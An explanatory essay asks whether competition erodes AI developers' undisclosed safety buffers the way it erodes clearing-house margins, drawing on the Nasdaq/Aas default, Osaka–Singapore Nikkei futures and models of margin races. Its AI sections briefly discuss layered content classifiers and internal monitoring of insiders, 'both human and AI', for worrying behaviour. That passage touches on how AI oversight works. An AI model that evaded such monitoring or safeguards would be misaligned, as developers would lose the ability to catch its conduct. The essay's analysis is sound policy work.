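# Does competition erode AI developers' safety margins the way it erodes margins at exchanges?

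## What is margin at an exchange, and what is its counterpart at an AI developer?

Margin is collateral that a trader hands over in advance to cover losses if the trader later fails to pay. Futures exchanges, and the clearing houses that guarantee their trades, decide how much to require. Higher margins make the market safer but trading more expensive, since traders can't use that cash for anything else. Regulators have long feared a race to the bottom, in which rival exchanges cut margins to win each other's customers, each expecting to lose business if it doesn't.

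Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar choice. Another month of testing, or a safeguard that may turn out to be unnecessary, costs money and delays a product while competitors keep releasing theirs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had this problem in mind when it published its first safety policy in 2023. When it revised the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them.

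The market case is older and much easier to measure.

### A futures trade and its two kinds of margin

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed today. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of stock index futures from a bank. The fund gains if the index rises, and the bank gains if it falls. Neither pays the $10 million up front, so each relies on the other to pay what it owes later, and either might be bankrupt by then.

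A clearing house, also called a central counterparty or CCP, deals with this by stepping between the two sides, so that the fund and the bank each have a contract with it instead of with each other. As long as both keep paying, the clearing house neither makes nor loses money when the index moves, because it collects from one side what it owes the other. Most traders use a clearing house through a clearing member, typically a bank or broker, which deals with it directly and is responsible for its clients' payments.

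If the index drops 1% on Tuesday, the fund owes $100,000, which the clearing house collects and passes to the bank. This daily payment, called variation margin, settles losses that have already happened.

Initial margin covers losses that have not happened yet. If the fund fails to pay on Wednesday morning, the clearing house still owes the bank its gains. It must also sell the fund's position, perhaps by auctioning it to other members, and the index may keep falling in the meantime. The fund's initial margin covers the fall between its last payment and the sale. *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), by three international bodies of financial regulators (BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO), splits initial margin into a core amount for ordinary price risk and "add-ons" for other risks, such as a position too large to sell quickly. In this business, "margin"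 alone normally means initial margin.

Futures margin is a performance bond that both buyer and seller post. Stock margin is a down payment on shares bought with borrowed money, and in the United States in 1988 it was 50% for most investors. According to the Chicago Fed's *Setting Futures Margins* (1988), the futures exchanges' rule of thumb at the time was to set margin at the largest one-day price move they expected, plus a cushion. For a speculator in the S&P 500 contract, this came to $19,000, or roughly 15% of the contract's value.

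The cushion has since become a statistical standard. Clearing houses must collect enough initial margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated range of losses during the close-out period, meaning the time they need to dispose of a defaulter's position, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Skin in the Game* (2015). The European Union keeps 99% for exchange-traded products and asks for 99.5% on over-the-counter derivatives, which traders negotiate privately, as ESMA's *Calibration of confidence interval for CCP margin requirements* (2023) sets out. (ESMA is the EU's markets regulator.)

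Margin can still lag behind changes in a trader's position. In *Is there a "race to the bottom" in central counterparties competition?*, a study for the Dutch central bank, Zhu (2011) noted that the clearing houses she examined calculated margin on positions at the end of one day and received it at the start of the next. A trader who builds up a large position in the morning may not have enough margin to cover it by lunchtime, so clearing houses can also call for margin during the day.

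### What a thinner margin looks like from outside

A margin breach is a day when a position loses more than the margin held against it. Under a 99% standard, breaches should happen on about 1% of days in normal markets.

Take the fund's $10 million position, and assume that the index has a daily volatility of 2% and that its returns follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. One standard deviation of daily profit or loss is then $200,000. On a normal curve, 99% of outcomes are better than a loss of 2.326 standard deviations, and 95% are better than a loss of 1.645. So for one day's cover:

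- at 99%, margin = 2.326 × $200,000, or about $465,000
- at 95%, margin = 1.645 × $200,000, or about $329,000

Lowering the margin's coverage from 99% of days to 95% cuts the margin by 29%, which frees about $136,000 for the fund on every day it holds the position. Expected breaches rise from 2.5 to 12.5 in a year of 250 trading days, and the average loss beyond the margin on a breach day rises from about $68,000 to about $84,000. Together, these increases make the expected uncovered loss over a year roughly six times as large.

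Hardly anyone would notice the cut. On about 240 of the 250 days, the lower and higher margins either both cover the day's loss or both fall short. In the first month after the cut (21 trading days), there is about a one in three chance of no breach at all. A breach on its own costs the clearing house nothing, because the fund pays what it owes the next morning, as it would have anyway. The missing $136,000 matters only if the fund goes under on one of the few days when the price moves a long way. Those two events do tend to happen together, since big losses bankrupt traders.

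Real prices make extreme moves more often than the normal curve predicts, so true 99% cover would require more than $465,000. That figure is also based on the clearing house selling the position in one day. If it needs two days, and the two days' price moves are independent, the margin has to grow by a factor of the square root of two, to about $658,000. A clearing house could therefore keep "99%" in its rulebook and still collect much less margin by assuming that it can sell faster.

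### Who pays when the margin runs out

If a defaulter's margin doesn't cover the loss, the clearing house turns to other money in a fixed order, which the industry calls the default waterfall. Under *Article 45 Default waterfall*, the British version of a rule that began in EU law, the order is:

1. the margin of the member that defaulted
2. the defaulter's own contribution to the default fund, a pool into which all members pay
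3. money the clearing house has set aside from its own capital
4. the default fund contributions of the other members

A clearing house's pooled money should cover the failure of the member with the largest exposures in "extreme but plausible" conditions, or of the two members with the largest exposures if the clearing house is important to several countries' financial systems. If that money runs out, a typical clearing house can demand more from the remaining members or hold back part of the gains it owes them.

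Clearing houses contribute little of the pooled money themselves. Their share was between 1% and 6% at several large clearing houses that the Reserve Bank of Australia compared. For instance, the London service that clears interest rate swaps had £30 million of its own capital to absorb losses before the £2,726 million from members.

Most defaults don't get that far. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its interest rate swaps in London had a face value of $9 trillion, and winding them down used only about a third of the margin. The Bank for International Settlements' *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) compares this with the default of Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader who had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would converge. In September 2018 the prices diverged, and Aas failed to meet a margin call from the Swedish clearing house Nasdaq Clearing. Nasdaq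 auctioned his position, and the loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million. Nasdaq's capital covered the first €7 million. The remaining €107 million or so came from a €166 million fund that belonged to the other members, who had no part in the trade.

Nasdaq started with a seemingly cautious margin formula for Aas, which covered 99.2% of the previous year's two-day price moves, plus a quarter of the biggest one. It then took 50% off because it expected German and Nordic prices to keep moving in parallel, and it charged no add-on for size, although the position made up a large share of a shrinking market. The BIS called the reasons unclear, and mentioned that some observers had suggested competition sometimes influences how clearing houses set margins.

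The order of payment also varies more than the British rule implies. In December 2013 the Korean firm HanMag Securities entered 36,000 mispriced options orders because its system treated options with a year to run as if they expired that day. It lost about $40 million in under two minutes. Korean law made the exchange's clearing house liable only once a default loss passed the equivalent of $190 million, so the other members had to cover the loss (McPartland and Lewis 2017, *The Goldilocks Problem*). The sums were small for the global banks among them, but many of those banks' executives had expected to top up a default fund at most once in their careers, and getting the payments approved was apparently an ordeal. The Korean regulator then sought to change the law so that the clearing house would pay before its members did.

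### Safety buffers at an AI developer

Instead of collateral, an AI developer can hold a safety buffer, which is precaution beyond what it expects to need. Some of this buffer appears in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Some appears in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards released with a new model. The rest is an undisclosed buffer. No published rule requires it and outsiders can't see it, so the company could reduce it without them noticing.

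Time is the simplest buffer. A developer can release a model as soon as the planned tests are done, or leave a few weeks for unexpected problems. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests that could keep pace, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. The announcement set no minimum number of days. Outsiders know the release date and can read the results, but they usually don't know when testing began or which tests the developer dropped for lack of time.

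The gap between a model's measured capability and the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards is a closer counterpart to the $465,000. OpenAI's 2025 framework had two such levels. A model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needed adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, needed them during development as well. If the threshold is 60 on a test that can be wrong by 10 points either way, a developer that switches on its safeguards at a score of 50 has allowed for the error. A developer that waits for a score of 60 could release a model without those safeguards when its true level is nearly 70.

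Real thresholds aren't that tidy, and Anthropic found its own far more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Where Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a line, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which is a buffer in the full sense of the word. Outsiders can read the wording of a company's threshold and often see some of the scores, but the company decides internally when to act. If it waited a little longer next time, the published documents might look much the same.

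Developers also stack safeguards so that one catches what another misses, a principle OpenAI calls "defense in depth". Anthropic screens both users' messages and the model's answers with classifiers, which are separate programs trained to spot dangerous content. Outsiders can test the result by sending the model harmful requests, but they can't easily count the layers. Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of such requests, independently of each other. Together they miss 1 in 400. If the developer removes one to save computing costs, the miss rate rises twentyfold, to 1 in 20, but a tester would still see the system block 19 of every 20 requests. The lost protection is hard to see from outside, as the missing $136,000 was.

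Security is even harder to see. Its main purpose is to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. There is a limit to what one company can do. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Within that limit, a developer can spend more or less on security without customers noticing any difference in the product. Publishing the details would help attackers, so even a very open company has a reason to keep them secret.

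Another counterpart is the monitoring of models inside the company, where staff use them before release and, increasingly, to build the next ones. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". This was a nonbinding target on which the company would publicly grade itself. Internal monitoring leaves no trace in the product, so outsiders know about it only if the developer reports on it or lets someone in to look.

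Some of these gaps have narrowed. OpenAI said it would keep publishing its findings with each major release. Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages redacted. In certain cases it also promised a review by outside experts who would see nearly everything, but it said its models did not yet require such a review.

### The margin above the model

Clearing houses have an undisclosed buffer of their own. Someone with enough authority can override the formula's margin if they think it is wrong. A clearing house might, for example, raise margins ahead of an election, before prices show any sign of trouble.

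BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO surveyed 28 clearing houses and found that 42% had overridden their margin model since 2020. About 68% had a process for deciding when to do so, and 32% of those made the process public, or roughly one in five of all the clearing houses surveyed. Few had a specific trigger, and the decision usually rested on the judgment of senior people in exceptional circumstances. An override can set margin above or below the model's figure. Clearing houses said they used overrides to ensure enough cover, but also to limit sudden increases, since margins that jump in a crisis can make it worse (the problem of procyclicality).

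The margin a clearing house charges above its formula is the closest match to an undisclosed buffer at an AI developer. No published rule requires this extra margin, it depends on a few people's judgment, and a clearing house that stopped charging it would still be following its model exactly.

Clearing houses disclose much more about the ordinary part of margin, at least to the people whose money is at stake. Under the EU's regulation on clearing houses (EUR-Lex, 2025), they must give members a simulation tool that shows how much margin a new trade would add, and a clear account of the model, including its assumptions, its limits and any add-ons. The general public gets less, mainly quarterly figures published one to two months late. In the survey, 41% of clearing houses raised the concern that there is already too much disclosure, and some feared that traders who could reconstruct the model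 would adjust their portfolios to suit it. AI developers similarly worry that describing their filters would help people get past them.

Regulators have been trying to make overrides more transparent. The 2025 proposals would have clearing houses define in advance when an override may be justified and who can order one, review each case afterwards, and tell their supervisors how large the overrides were and how long they lasted. In May 2026 CPMI-IOSCO, two of the three bodies behind the survey, consulted on adding this to international guidance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *CPMI IOSCO consult on updated guidance and public disclosures* (2026), the draft also covers public disclosure of how overrides work. Clearing houses would report the size of each override only to the authorities.

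The table pairs the parts of the margin system with their nearest equivalents at an AI developer. Several pairs match only loosely, mostly because margin, unlike a safeguard, is money.

| At a clearing house | At an AI developer | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Initial margin | Distance between measured capability and the level that triggers safeguards | Fairly close: both allow for being wrong about a risk, but only margin comes in dollars |
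| Assumed time to sell a defaulter's position | Testing time before release | Loose: one is an estimate of how long losses run, the other is time spent looking for faults |
| Daily variation margin | Monitoring of internal use | Loose: both are frequent checks, but monitoring settles no debts |
| Entry requirements for members | Security | Loose: both keep out people who could cause a loss, but members apply openly and thieves don't |
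| Layers of the default waterfall | Overlapping safeguards | Loose: the waterfall pays for a loss afterwards, while safeguards try to prevent one |
| Margin breach | A model that proves more dangerous than its safeguards allow for | Loose: prices reveal breaches daily, and AI has no such price |
| Discretionary margin above the model | Undisclosed buffer | Closest: both rest on private judgment and can shrink without breaking a published rule |

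## Why would a clearing house collect less margin than is safe?

A clearing house earns a fee on every trade it clears, and margin makes trades more expensive for its customers. Cutting margin therefore brings in business right away. Any losses from collecting too little come later, and the clearing house bears only part of them.

Suppose a clearing house has $10 million of its own capital at stake and could earn another $2 million a year by trimming its margins. The thinner margins create a 1% chance each year of a $500 million loss beyond what a defaulting member has posted. That is an expected loss of $5 million a year, more than the cut earns. But the clearing house can lose only its own $10 million, so its share of the expected loss is just $100,000 a year. Its members, or in the worst case the traders whose gains it can't pay, bear the other $4.9 million. If it had $300 million at stake,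 its share would be $3 million a year, and it would leave the margins alone because the cut would lose it money on average.

### Limited liability and capital

Huang (2019), in *Central counterparty capitalization and misaligned incentives*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, turned this problem into a model. Traders sell insurance against an event such as a fall in a bond's value, and some of them will walk away if the event happens and they owe more than they have posted. The clearing house can't tell which ones, so it sets one margin for everybody. A higher margin prevents defaults but also drives away business. The clearing house tries to maximize:

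expected profit = fees − p × min(L, K) − cost of holding K

Here p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that reaches the clearing house, and K is its own capital. The term min(L, K), the smaller of the two, represents limited liability, so losses beyond K do not affect the calculation.

Without a capital requirement, this clearing house holds no capital and sets a low margin, because capital costs money and could be lost when traders default. A capital requirement raises the margin, and if fees are low, a large enough requirement raises it until nobody defaults. Above a certain fee, the clearing house gains more from extra volume than it risks in capital, so however much capital it must hold, it keeps the margin just low enough to attract traders who will default if things go badly. The capital then helps pay for defaults but can't rule them out. Real fees vary widely. According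 to Huang, the London clearing house LCH charged $0.90 to $18 per million to clear a new interest rate swap, and less than $0.003 per million for shares.

A member-owned clearing house does better in the model. It holds more capital and sets a lower margin because it counts the cost of posting margin as its own. A low margin can be safe if enough other money is available to cover losses.

Huang then looked at quarterly disclosures from 44 clearing houses between 2015 and 2017. Among the for-profit ones, 1% more capital at stake was associated with about 0.67% more initial margin. For the average for-profit clearing house, that is $380,000 more capital and roughly $94 million more margin. (The paper gives $9.1 million, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) For-profit clearing houses had about 38% as much capital at stake as member-owned ones that held the same amount of margin.

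These figures fit the theory, but they don't establish that capital makes clearing houses prudent. Huang measured the total margin collected, which rises when a clearing house takes on more trades, even if it charges the same for each. A growing clearing house might well add capital at the same time. The analysis controls for lasting differences between clearing houses and for changes over time in each jurisdiction, but not for the volume of trades.

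### What pushes the other way

A clearing house's members bear the losses that it doesn't, and they have some influence over it. They want each other's positions well covered, and Huang notes that members have called on clearing houses to put up more of their own capital. But each member also has to post margin, so it has reason to want strict terms for the others and easy terms for itself.

Sharing losses also affects how carefully members behave. A careful member is more likely to survive a crisis, but it must then help cover the losses of members that didn't. The more it expects to pay, the less it gains from being careful. Money already in a shared default fund makes those losses easier to cover. In *A Theory of Collateral Requirements for Central Counterparties*, Wang, Capponi and Zhang found that, for this reason, a dollar in the default fund encourages prudence more than a dollar of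 initial margin. However, they assumed that the clearing house wants what is best for the whole market, an assumption Huang dropped.

Reputation also gives a clearing house a reason to be careful, because one that expects decades of fees has a lot to lose by failing, even if it has little capital. Huang's model covers a single round of trading and leaves this out, but the paper argues that future profits don't always encourage caution. A risky new product, such as Bitcoin futures, can raise both a clearing house's expected profits and its risk.

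Customers also have very few failures to learn from. The BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counted three in 50 years, in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong, all of which began when members failed to meet margin calls. Huang adds one in New Zealand in 1989. So a clearing house with thin margins could keep a good reputation for a very long time.

A clearing house might also collect too little margin on purpose if the reward were large enough. The more of a customer's trades it handles, the more of them it can offset against each other, and the less margin it needs for the same level of safety. A clearing house that gains business can therefore ask for less margin, which attracts more business. Krahnen and Pelizzon (2016), in *"Predatory" Margins and the Regulation and Supervision of Central Counterparty Clearing Houses*, argued that a clearing house could exploit this by cutting its margins below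 a safe level for a while, driving out its rivals and then charging more. They called this "predatory margining", and warned that the added risk to the financial system is hard to observe and has no price. Their argument is mainly about incentives, and they described empirical studies of clearing houses as rare.

### A race that nobody intends

*Hidden Illiquidity with Multiple Central Counterparties* (Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan, 2015) shows how margins can also end up too low when every clearing house is trying to collect exactly what it needs.

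Large positions are disproportionately expensive to sell. If a dealer defaults, a clearing house that has to replace a $1 billion swap may find several firms willing to trade. For a $10 billion swap it may find few, and they will want a better price. In a simple model, selling x units moves the price against the seller by x per unit, so the total cost is x × x, or x². A position of 10 therefore costs 100 to sell, and a single clearing house would charge a margin of 100.

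Now suppose the dealer splits the position equally between two clearing houses that use this formula. Each sees a position of 5 and collects 25, so the dealer posts 50 instead of 100. But if the dealer fails, both clearing houses have to sell at once, and the price moves by 10 rather than 5. Each loses 5 × 10 = 50, which is twice what it holds. With ten clearing houses, the dealer would post only 10 in total, while selling the whole position would still cost 100. The formula is meant to discourage large positions, but it also gives dealers a reason to split them among clearing houses, none of which can see the full position.

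The two clearing houses can fix this by both doubling their charge to 2x², so that each collects 50 on a position of 5. The charges can also differ. If one charges 3x² and the other 1.5x², the dealer pays least by placing a third of the position with the first and two thirds with the second, and they collect 33 and 67. In general, if the true cost is Gx² and the two charges are F₁x² and F₂x², the margins are sufficient when 1/F₁ + 1/F₂ = 1/G. Regulators make clearing houses test their margins against past data, but a formula can fit that data well and still set margins too low, because it leaves out what the dealer holds elsewhere.

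The fix works only if the clearing houses agree on G, which is hard to estimate because major dealers seldom fail and ordinary trading provides little evidence of what would happen if one did. Suppose a cautious clearing house thinks the cost is x², and its rival thinks it is 0.8x². Each begins by charging its own estimate. It then works out the dealer's full position and resets its charge to cover the loss it expects on the part it holds. The dealer then moves business to wherever the total margin is lowest, and the clearing houses reset their charges again. The table shows this process for a position of 10. In the formulas, x is the part of the position held at that clearing house.

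| Round | Cautious house: charge | Cautious house: position | Rival: charge | Rival: position | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00x² | 4.4 | 0.80x² | 5.6 | 44 |
| 1 | 2.25x² | 3.9 | 1.44x² | 6.1 | 88 |
| 3 | 2.95x² | 2.9 | 1.21x² | 7.1 | 86 |
| 9 | 8.45x² | 1.0 | 0.91x² | 9.0 | 82 |
| In the end | Out of business | 0 | 0.80x² | 10 | 80 |

Both clearing houses first raise their charges to allow for the part of the position the other holds. The cautious one raises its charge by more, so it loses business. It then holds a smaller part of the position and has to raise its charge again to cover the effect of the rest. As its rival's share grows, the rival can lower its charge again. Eventually the rival holds the whole position with a margin of 80, which is 20 too little if the cautious clearing house was right about the cost.

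Glasserman and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, although the cautious clearing house never cuts its margins and its rival always tries to collect what it thinks it needs. Margin can still fall short because the dealer moves to whichever clearing house has the lower estimate. That estimate could be correct, but if the two estimates are independent and each is as likely to be too high as too low, the lower one will be too low three times out of four.

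In practice this should happen more slowly, and perhaps only partly. The model has one dealer who cares only about margin. Real dealers can clear a trade only where the other side is also a member, and they can't freely divide the positions they hold for clients. Still, they have a reason to split their positions as far as they can.

One remedy is for clearing houses to share information about members' positions, but those positions are commercially sensitive. Glasserman and colleagues suggested that a clearing house could assume each member has large positions elsewhere, charge accordingly, and offer a discount to members who show that they don't. To better estimate the cost of closing out a defaulting member's positions, it could also require other members to quote prices at which they would commit to trade after a default.

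### Who paid for the Nasdaq default

When the power trader Einar Aas defaulted in 2018, Nasdaq Clearing's own capital covered only about 6% of the loss beyond his collateral. The other members had two business days to cover the loss or face default themselves, according to *Nasdaq Clearing fined $36 million in Sweden over 2018 trader default* (Buli, 2021). Some of these members were municipalities and municipally owned companies.

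The members seem to have recovered most of the roughly €107 million they had covered, although they had needed to find the cash almost at once. Aas agreed to have his estate liquidated, and Nasdaq promised in its *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018) to share whatever it recovered among the members in proportion. Nasdaq also paid them about €20 million. It later put their final losses at 250 to 350 million Swedish kronor, or roughly €25 million to €35 million.

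Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor. An appeal court reduced this to 250 million in 2022, and the country's highest administrative court declined to hear a further appeal in 2023, as Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine* records. The fine, the lost capital and the payment to members together cost Nasdaq around €50 million, more than its members finally lost. Part of the fine was for other failings, but a clearing house that survives a default can still lose more than the capital it had at stake. However, the total took five years to become final, and much of it depended on a regulator deciding to act.

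Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) is mostly about weak controls. Nasdaq set a minimum level of capital for each category of member, however large a member's positions were. Aas was the only private individual among the commodity members, and Nasdaq checked members' finances once a year, using their annual reports. Nasdaq had also assumed it could close most of his contracts in two to four days, but it kept them for ten months, alongside trades that offset most of the risk. The regulator disagreed with Nasdaq's claim that this was a perfect hedge.

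The same decision also describes a margin error that began in 2015, when Nasdaq failed to adjust a calculation as one type of contract switched from euros to kronor. On one day in November 2018, two months after Aas defaulted, the error left margins about €50 million too low. Finansinspektionen later clarified that it had neither evaluated nor established any causal link between the error and the losses from the default.

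The regulator published much less about the margin model itself. Finansinspektionen's *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021), a three-page decision, found deficiencies in how Nasdaq calculated margins and in the size of its default fund. It closed the case because Nasdaq had a plan to fix them. It didn't explain what had caused the deficiencies.

Nasdaq might have halved Aas's margin and charged nothing extra for the size of his position because it wanted to keep a big customer, but neither the BIS nor the regulator produced any evidence of that motive. The BIS did mention competitive pressure when it discussed his margin, but the article it cited was published in 2015, three years before the default, so it can't have been about this case. Nasdaq blamed "extraordinary fluctuations" in the gap between Nordic and German prices. Many other members also had margin breaches around the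 time of the default, according to FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches*, which would fit either a freak price move or margins that were generally too thin.

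## Did traders leave when Osaka raised its margins above Singapore's?

Many traders did leave, but margin was only one of their reasons. In the early 1990s, exchanges in Osaka and Singapore both offered futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of leading Japanese shares. Singapore's exchange, SIMEX, had launched its contract in 1986, and Osaka followed in 1988. By 1990 Osaka's contract had overtaken Chicago's S&P 500 contract in trading value, according to JPX, which now owns the Osaka exchange.

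Osaka then raised its customer margin four times in sixteen months, from 9% of a position's value to 30%. SIMEX charged about 11%, and later about 15%. *Some Evidence on the Re-Regulation of Japanese Equity Derivatives Markets* (Bongartz, 1995) reported that Osaka's volume averaged 1.4 million contracts a month in 1990 and 1991, but 0.8 million from January 1992 to August 1993.

On a $10 million position, a customer's margin in Osaka rose from $900,000 to $3 million, compared with $1.5 million at SIMEX, which required 15%. The part that Osaka required in cash, which earned no interest, rose from $300,000 (3% of the position) to $1.3 million (13%). If the customer could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the lost interest rose from $15,000 a year to $65,000.

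But besides raising its margins, Osaka several times tightened its limit on how fast the quoted price could move when buy and sell orders didn't match.

| Month | Customer margin in Osaka | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 1990 | 9% to 15% | Quoted price may move 50 points in 6 minutes, instead of 90 in 5 |
| January 1991 | 15% to 20% | No other major change |
| June 1991 | 20% to 25% | 30 points in 5 minutes |
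| December 1991 | 25% to 30% | 20 points in 5 minutes after 3 p.m. |
| February 1992 | 30% | Trading ends 10 minutes earlier |
| March 1992 | 30% | Commissions double |

### Why Osaka raised its margins

Japanese share prices collapsed in 1990, and the Ministry of Finance and the Tokyo Stock Exchange blamed futures. They were especially worried about arbitrage. When futures cost more than the shares behind them, arbitrageurs sold futures and bought the shares, then sold the shares in bulk on the day the futures expired. Officials thought these trades made share prices volatile and scared off small investors.

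Tokyo also had a commercial grievance, because it relied mostly on commissions from share trading and was losing money while Osaka profited from futures. With the ministry's support, Tokyo pressed Osaka to restrict the futures market, and Osaka resisted. According to Bongartz, the higher margins were meant to make futures more expensive so that investors would buy shares instead.

The size of the margin fits that account. Osaka didn't let the futures price move more than 3% from the previous day's close, so a 30% margin could cover the largest allowed fall ten days in a row. The true cushion was smaller, because share prices could fall faster. Few exchanges would require that much to protect against default. Singapore's 15% was about what speculators in the S&P 500 contract had to post in 1988.

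Osaka is an odd test of the race to the bottom because its regulators wanted less futures trading. An exchange free to set its own margins might have cut them as customers left, but Osaka still required a 30% margin in 1995.

### How much of the loss was due to margin?

The timing suggests that traders did not leave each time Osaka raised its margins. All four increases came within the two years when volume averaged 1.4 million contracts a month, though the last did so by only a few weeks. The big drop came afterwards, when average daily volume fell 46% between 1991 and 1992. By then Osaka had also tightened its price limits, shortened its trading day and doubled its commissions.

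The ministry also put pressure on traders directly. In February 1992 it began an unusually thorough audit of Morgan Stanley's Japanese business, one of the biggest arbitrageurs. The following week, the firm's arbitrage trading fell to 5.6 million shares, from an average of 22 million in the weeks before. In August the ministry asked banks to stop selling futures as a hedge against falls in their shares, and Bongartz at one point dates the decline in futures trading from that request.

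Bongartz gives four reasons why trade went to Singapore. SIMEX's traders shouted their orders in a pit, which handled sudden bursts of orders better than Osaka's electronic system. SIMEX had no daily price limit, and it promoted its contract aggressively. Its margin rules also let traders offset bought positions against sold ones, while Osaka charged margin on both. Only the last reason concerns margin, although Bongartz also blames Osaka's higher costs in general.

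The price limits seem to have done a lot of damage to Osaka's market. If share prices fell quickly, the limits kept the futures price there from falling as fast, and trading stopped. A pension fund trying to protect its shares by selling futures would have been unable to sell in Osaka when it needed to, but it could still sell in Singapore.

In *Race to the Center*, an International Monetary Fund working paper later published in a journal in 2001, Ito and Lin (1996) tried to isolate the effect of margin by examining how volume, returns and price volatility changed on both exchanges when either one changed its requirement. This is a better test than looking at Osaka's volume alone, because news about Japanese shares should affect both markets, while a margin change at one exchange should move business between them.

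They found that a margin increase reduced volume on the exchange that made it and shifted trade to the other. They attributed Osaka's loss of market share "partly" to its higher trading costs, which included margin. But Osaka tightened its price limits in the same month as three of its four margin increases, which makes the effects hard to separate. Only the January 1991 increase came without tighter price limits.

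Ito and Lin also found that margin changes had no systematic effect on volatility. So the higher margins drove business away from Osaka without calming the market, which had been much of their purpose.

A later study, *The trading dynamics of close-substitute futures markets* (2004), also found that Osaka's margin policy influenced trading on both exchanges. It recommended that the authorities in such closely linked markets coordinate, or at least tell each other their plans.

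Osaka still had roughly two thirds of the trade by value between July and October 1994. *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek's study of the trader who bankrupted the British bank Barings, gives daily averages for those months of about 21,600 contracts in Osaka and 20,600 in Singapore, and Osaka's contract was twice as large. These figures are hard to reconcile with a later report in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, that the greatest liquidity had stayed in Singapore even after Japan relaxed many of its rules. The 2004 study also calls Singapore the less liquid of the two markets.

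Osaka averaged around 450,000 contracts a month in 1994, well below the 800,000 of 1992–93, although its margin hadn't gone up since 1991. Something else was keeping trade down. Traders may simply prefer a market where other traders already are, in which case they can keep leaving long after the original cause has stopped getting worse.

### Was Singapore's margin too low?

SIMEX raised its margin requirement from about 11% to about 15%, the highest for any of its futures, and its volume still grew. This is consistent with customers caring about the difference between the two exchanges' margins, because 15% was still only half of Osaka's 30%. SIMEX could therefore be more careful than before without losing its advantage.

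*Nonlinear Dynamics of the Nikkei Stock Average Futures* (Tse, 1995) provides the most direct evidence on safety. Tse modeled SIMEX's Nikkei price movements and calculated the maintenance margin (the level below which a trader has to top up the account) needed to keep failures under a chosen rate. Compared with those estimates, SIMEX's requirements "appear to be adequate".

The Nikkei case is good evidence that customers move when margins differ, which is one of the conditions for a race to the bottom. It isn't evidence that Singapore's margins fell below a safe level, since the gap opened mainly because Osaka raised its margins far above that level.

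### Why the two sides couldn't agree on common rules

Japanese officials noticed the trade leaving and asked SIMEX to bring its rules closer to theirs. The talks began in autumn 1992, continued into spring 1993 and ended without agreement. Bongartz presumes that the officials wanted SIMEX to raise its margins and commissions to Osaka's level.

SIMEX had clear reasons to refuse. Nikkei futures made up a large part of its total volume, and matching Osaka's costs would have removed one of its main attractions. Japan wanted the change to support share prices in Tokyo, which were not Singapore's responsibility. The talks might have gone differently if SIMEX had thought its own margins were dangerously low, but a 30% margin was more than anyone needed to guard against default.

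In 1990 Japanese regulators pressured the American Stock Exchange into dropping its Nikkei warrants (securities that work much like options), which were among its most heavily traded products. Japan also had some leverage over SIMEX, because the newspaper group Nihon Keizai Shimbun owned the index and licensed it to foreign exchanges.

In December 1992, during the talks, Japan's finance minister announced a plan to replace the Nikkei 225 contract with one on a new index, the Nikkei 300. SIMEX and the Chicago exchange that also traded the old contract objected to losing a lucrative product, and the Japanese side agreed to keep it for at least two and a half years. Traders showed little interest in the Nikkei 300 contract. If Osaka had dropped the old contract while Singapore kept it, even more trading would probably have moved to Singapore.

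### What each exchange knew about Barings

Barings was one of the firms that moved. Brown and Steenbeek describe how, after Osaka tightened its rules, the bank's Japanese arm began sending Nikkei orders to Singapore because trading there was easier and cheaper. Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore office, handled the trading and the record-keeping. From 1993 his official business included arbitrage between the exchanges, which meant buying Nikkei futures on whichever exchange was cheaper and selling the same amount on the other. Such a position is nearly riskless because a fall in the index produces a loss on one exchange and an equal gain on the other.

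In fact Leeson was betting that Japanese shares would rise, and he hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. Trading on two exchanges helped him explain why he needed so much cash, because each exchange required its own margin for the part of the position it held, even if the two parts canceled out. A real arbitrageur would also have needed a lot of money for very little risk. By the time Barings collapsed, it had sent its Singapore office about twice the group's capital, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

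Osaka regularly published the positions of its most active traders, so people there could see that Barings had bought an enormous number of futures. They couldn't see whether it had sold as many in Singapore, because SIMEX published no such list. When SIMEX officials grew worried about the size of Barings' position on their exchange, the bank's treasurer assured them that it could pay. He believed an opposite position in Osaka covered the risk. SIMEX could have checked Osaka's list, but apparently never did.

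Each exchange could see that its part of the position was dangerous, but could suppose that the other part made it safe. This is the reverse of the split-position problem, in which each clearing house underestimates the danger because it sees only part of a large position.

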